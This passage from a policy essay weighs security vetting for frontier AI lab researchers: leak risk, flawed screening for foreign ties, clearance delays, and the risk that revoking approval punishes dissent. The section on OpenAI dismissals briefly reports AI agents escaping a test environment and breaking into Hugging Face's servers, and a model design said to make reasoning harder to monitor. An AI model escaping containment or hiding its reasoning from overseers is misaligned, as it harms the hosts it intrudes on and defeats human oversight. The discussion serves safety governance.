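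A lab can also lose secrets if vetting drives researchers away. Under the leak rates assumed earlier, 100 people would produce 0.1 deliberate leaks a year on average, and vetting would prevent half of them, or 0.05. Suppose vetting also annoys one researcher enough to join a rival. If that person has more than a 5% chance of passing on the secret there, the lab can expect more leaks than it would without vetting. A leak to an American rival may matter less than one to a foreign state, but the lab also loses the researcher.

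Khawam and Schnabel respond by proposing light checks for most employees and close scrutiny for a few roles. That would spare most foreign staff but concentrate the burden on senior people. If the ten people who knew a recipe resembled MacroPolo's sample, about four would have studied in China. A lab would keep more of those four if it judged them by their contacts and conduct rather than by nationality. That wouldn't resolve every case, because government policy is to deny Chinese nationals licenses for weapons data. Khawam and Schnabel accept that labs may have to keep those researchers away from some tests of dangerous capabilities.

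### Mistakes in screening for foreign ties

Conduct-based criteria require skilled staff to interpret each person's contacts. The Pentagon had two people overseeing the vetting of 27,000 research awards for ties to adversaries, according to Sternstein (2026), in *After watchdog slams understaffing, AI to vet Pentagon-backed professors’ China ties*. After its inspector general found this staffing inadequate, the Pentagon said computers would do the screening.

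Academics and former intelligence officials warned that AI could misread when a partnership took place or what it involved. These details matter because the Pentagon's rules don't let it deny someone funding merely for having written a paper with a scientist in China. Officials are supposed to examine outside funding and affiliations. A program that counted every co-written paper as a suspicious contact would flag many innocent people, and analysts busy with those cases might overlook a real spy.

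So far these are predictions, and nobody appears to have published a count of professors the system wrongly flagged. David Cattler, who led the agency that investigates clearance applicants until September 2025, told Sternstein that automated tools were extremely useful for finding patterns in large datasets, but human analysts should assess context and intent.

A lab would face the same difficulty on a smaller scale. It may have only a few hundred researchers to check, so a person could read each file. But AI researchers write papers with dozens of coauthors in several countries, and a security officer from another field may find it hard to tell a close collaborator from someone who only shares an author list. Letting researchers explain a flagged contact before anyone decides would probably correct many of these mistakes with little extra work.

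### How long would researchers wait?

Government clearances would be the slowest form of vetting for a lab. In early 2025, the fastest 90% of new Top Secret clearances took about eight months on average. The Defense Department's security agency has since reduced its backlog, so the wait may now be shorter. Labs usually hire much faster. OpenAI's interview guide has told candidates to expect a decision within about a week of their final interviews.

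A recipe that stays valuable for five months could be out of date before a new hire is cleared to learn it. Suppose 100 people need clearances and the lab replaces 15 of them each year. If each newcomer waits eight months, the lab loses ten researcher-years of secret work annually. If only ten people need clearances and turnover is the same, it loses one researcher-year. Newcomers could do less sensitive work while they wait, but the lab presumably hired many of them for the sensitive work.

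A private check should be much faster because the lab doesn't have to wait in the government's queue. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues compared their third security level, where screening of new hires begins, to the practices of security-conscious defense contractors. They expected noticeable constraints at that level but thought a company could still work in a recognizable way. They described the fourth and fifth levels, which limit travel, communication and remote work, as "a fundamentally different mode of operation". At the fifth level, a lab would make no exceptions to its security rules even if critical systems had failed.

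Most of the lost speed would therefore come from the restrictions that accompany vetting at the higher levels. The experts RAND consulted broadly agreed that these restrictions would be expensive, and even those who stressed the costs did not generally dispute the need for security. They disagreed about whether the benefits were worth it for a particular organization. Participants from the intelligence community mostly considered measures such as shielded rooms essential against states, while some from ordinary cybersecurity doubted that they were necessary or cost-effective.

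Nobody measured how much research a lab would lose, and a panel of mostly security specialists was not well placed to estimate it. The dispute may continue until a lab tries the stricter measures and publishes the results.

Waiting for that evidence could leave a lab unprepared. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that a company can't build a screening program quickly in an emergency, so a lab that might need one should start years ahead. It would be paying for vetting before it knew whether the threat justified it.

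### Three dismissals at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI let researchers from two outside safety groups, METR and Redwood Research, examine its internal records of the incident. By October 1 it had dismissed three members of its safety staff. Tomek Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, Mikita Balesni had also worked on the investigation, and Jasmine Wang was a program manager.

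OpenAI said the three researchers had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*). It later added that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). The company has not said publicly what information was involved.

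The three gave their own account in an open letter, Korbak, Wang and Balesni's *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, and in posts on X:

- Korbak said a manager told him that the company had fired him because of how he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. Talking to METR, he said, was his job.
- Balesni said he was told that he spoke too much to outside safety groups. He had been working on an agreement between companies to keep AI models' reasoning readable, and said he had removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.
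- Wang said the company gave her access to an executive's email for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked. She opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes.

OpenAI described a pattern of misconduct and did not link the dismissals to METR (Forlini, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). But the company also told a reporter that the mishandling went beyond work with an outside evaluation group (NPR, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026), which suggests that this work was at least part of the complaint. METR declined to comment, and the public evidence doesn't settle which side is right.

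The three also denied leaking the material behind a September article in The Information about a secret technique in OpenAI's Astra model, a supposed new design that would make a model's reasoning harder for people to monitor. Such a design would be both an algorithmic secret and a safety problem. Outside evaluators could hardly judge the danger without learning something about the method, and a researcher who explained it to them might break the rules that protect it.

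Vetting does not appear to have played a part in the dismissals. But a lab that vets people also has to decide what counts as a breach of trust, and staff will be cautious if they can't tell what does. Korbak and colleagues wrote that OpenAI was developing its policies for the investigation while it was under way, and that their dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. They have an obvious interest in saying so, but the fear is plausible even if OpenAI had good grounds to dismiss them, because their colleagues don't know what those grounds were.

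The letter asks OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organizations. Sam Altman had promised in September to give independent evaluators employee-like access. A lab could put named evaluators on the access list for a secret, vet them as it vets its own staff, and write down what employees may tell them. Vetting would then make the lab more open, since it could show evaluators methods it would otherwise hide. Someone outside the lab would need a say in who passes, or the lab could reject a critic and call the decision a security matter.

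### Could revoking approval punish dissent?

A California employer can already dismiss most staff without giving a reason, so a lab there would gain little extra control over its researchers from being able to withdraw its own vetting approval. The danger is greater if the government grants the approval or several labs share it, because a researcher who lost it might then be unable to work at any frontier lab.

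J. Robert Oppenheimer's case shows that the same facts can lead to different clearance decisions. General Groves had him cleared in 1943 despite his Communist associations, because the bomb project needed him. In 1954, after Oppenheimer had opposed a crash program to build the hydrogen bomb, the Atomic Energy Commission revoked his clearance, relying partly on those associations. Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm voided that decision in 2022 because the process had been flawed.

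In April 2025, President Trump revoked the clearance of Chris Krebs, a former head of the federal cybersecurity agency who had rejected claims that the 2020 election was stolen. The order also suspended the clearances of people at SentinelOne, the security company where Krebs then worked. Krebs resigned from the company a week later. A frontier lab whose research depended on cleared staff would have a strong incentive to discourage them from criticizing the government.

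In March 2026, during a dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, wrote in court papers that the company's reliance on people with ties to China was among the department's concerns, according to the Post article quoted by Slashdot. The concern may have been sincere, but if the Pentagon also decided which of those people could keep working, Anthropic would find it harder to resist the department's other demands.

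Courts provide limited protection. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court held that the board that hears federal employees' appeals could not review the merits of a clearance denial. Agencies have their own appeal procedures and must explain a denial in as much detail as national security permits. A lab could adopt the same rule, which would have given Korbak the written reasons he says he never received. It could also keep paying researchers during an appeal and have someone outside their chain of management decide it. The decision would have to be quick, because the field might have changed by the time a researcher returned after six months.

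Staff also need a safe way to raise concerns before anyone threatens their access. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues put whistleblower protection at their second level and the screening of new hires at their third, so a lab that followed their framework would have the protection in place before it began screening. State law already protects some reports to officials, and a lab could also protect agreed conversations with outside evaluators. The manager who receives a safety complaint should not be able to revoke the complainant's access.
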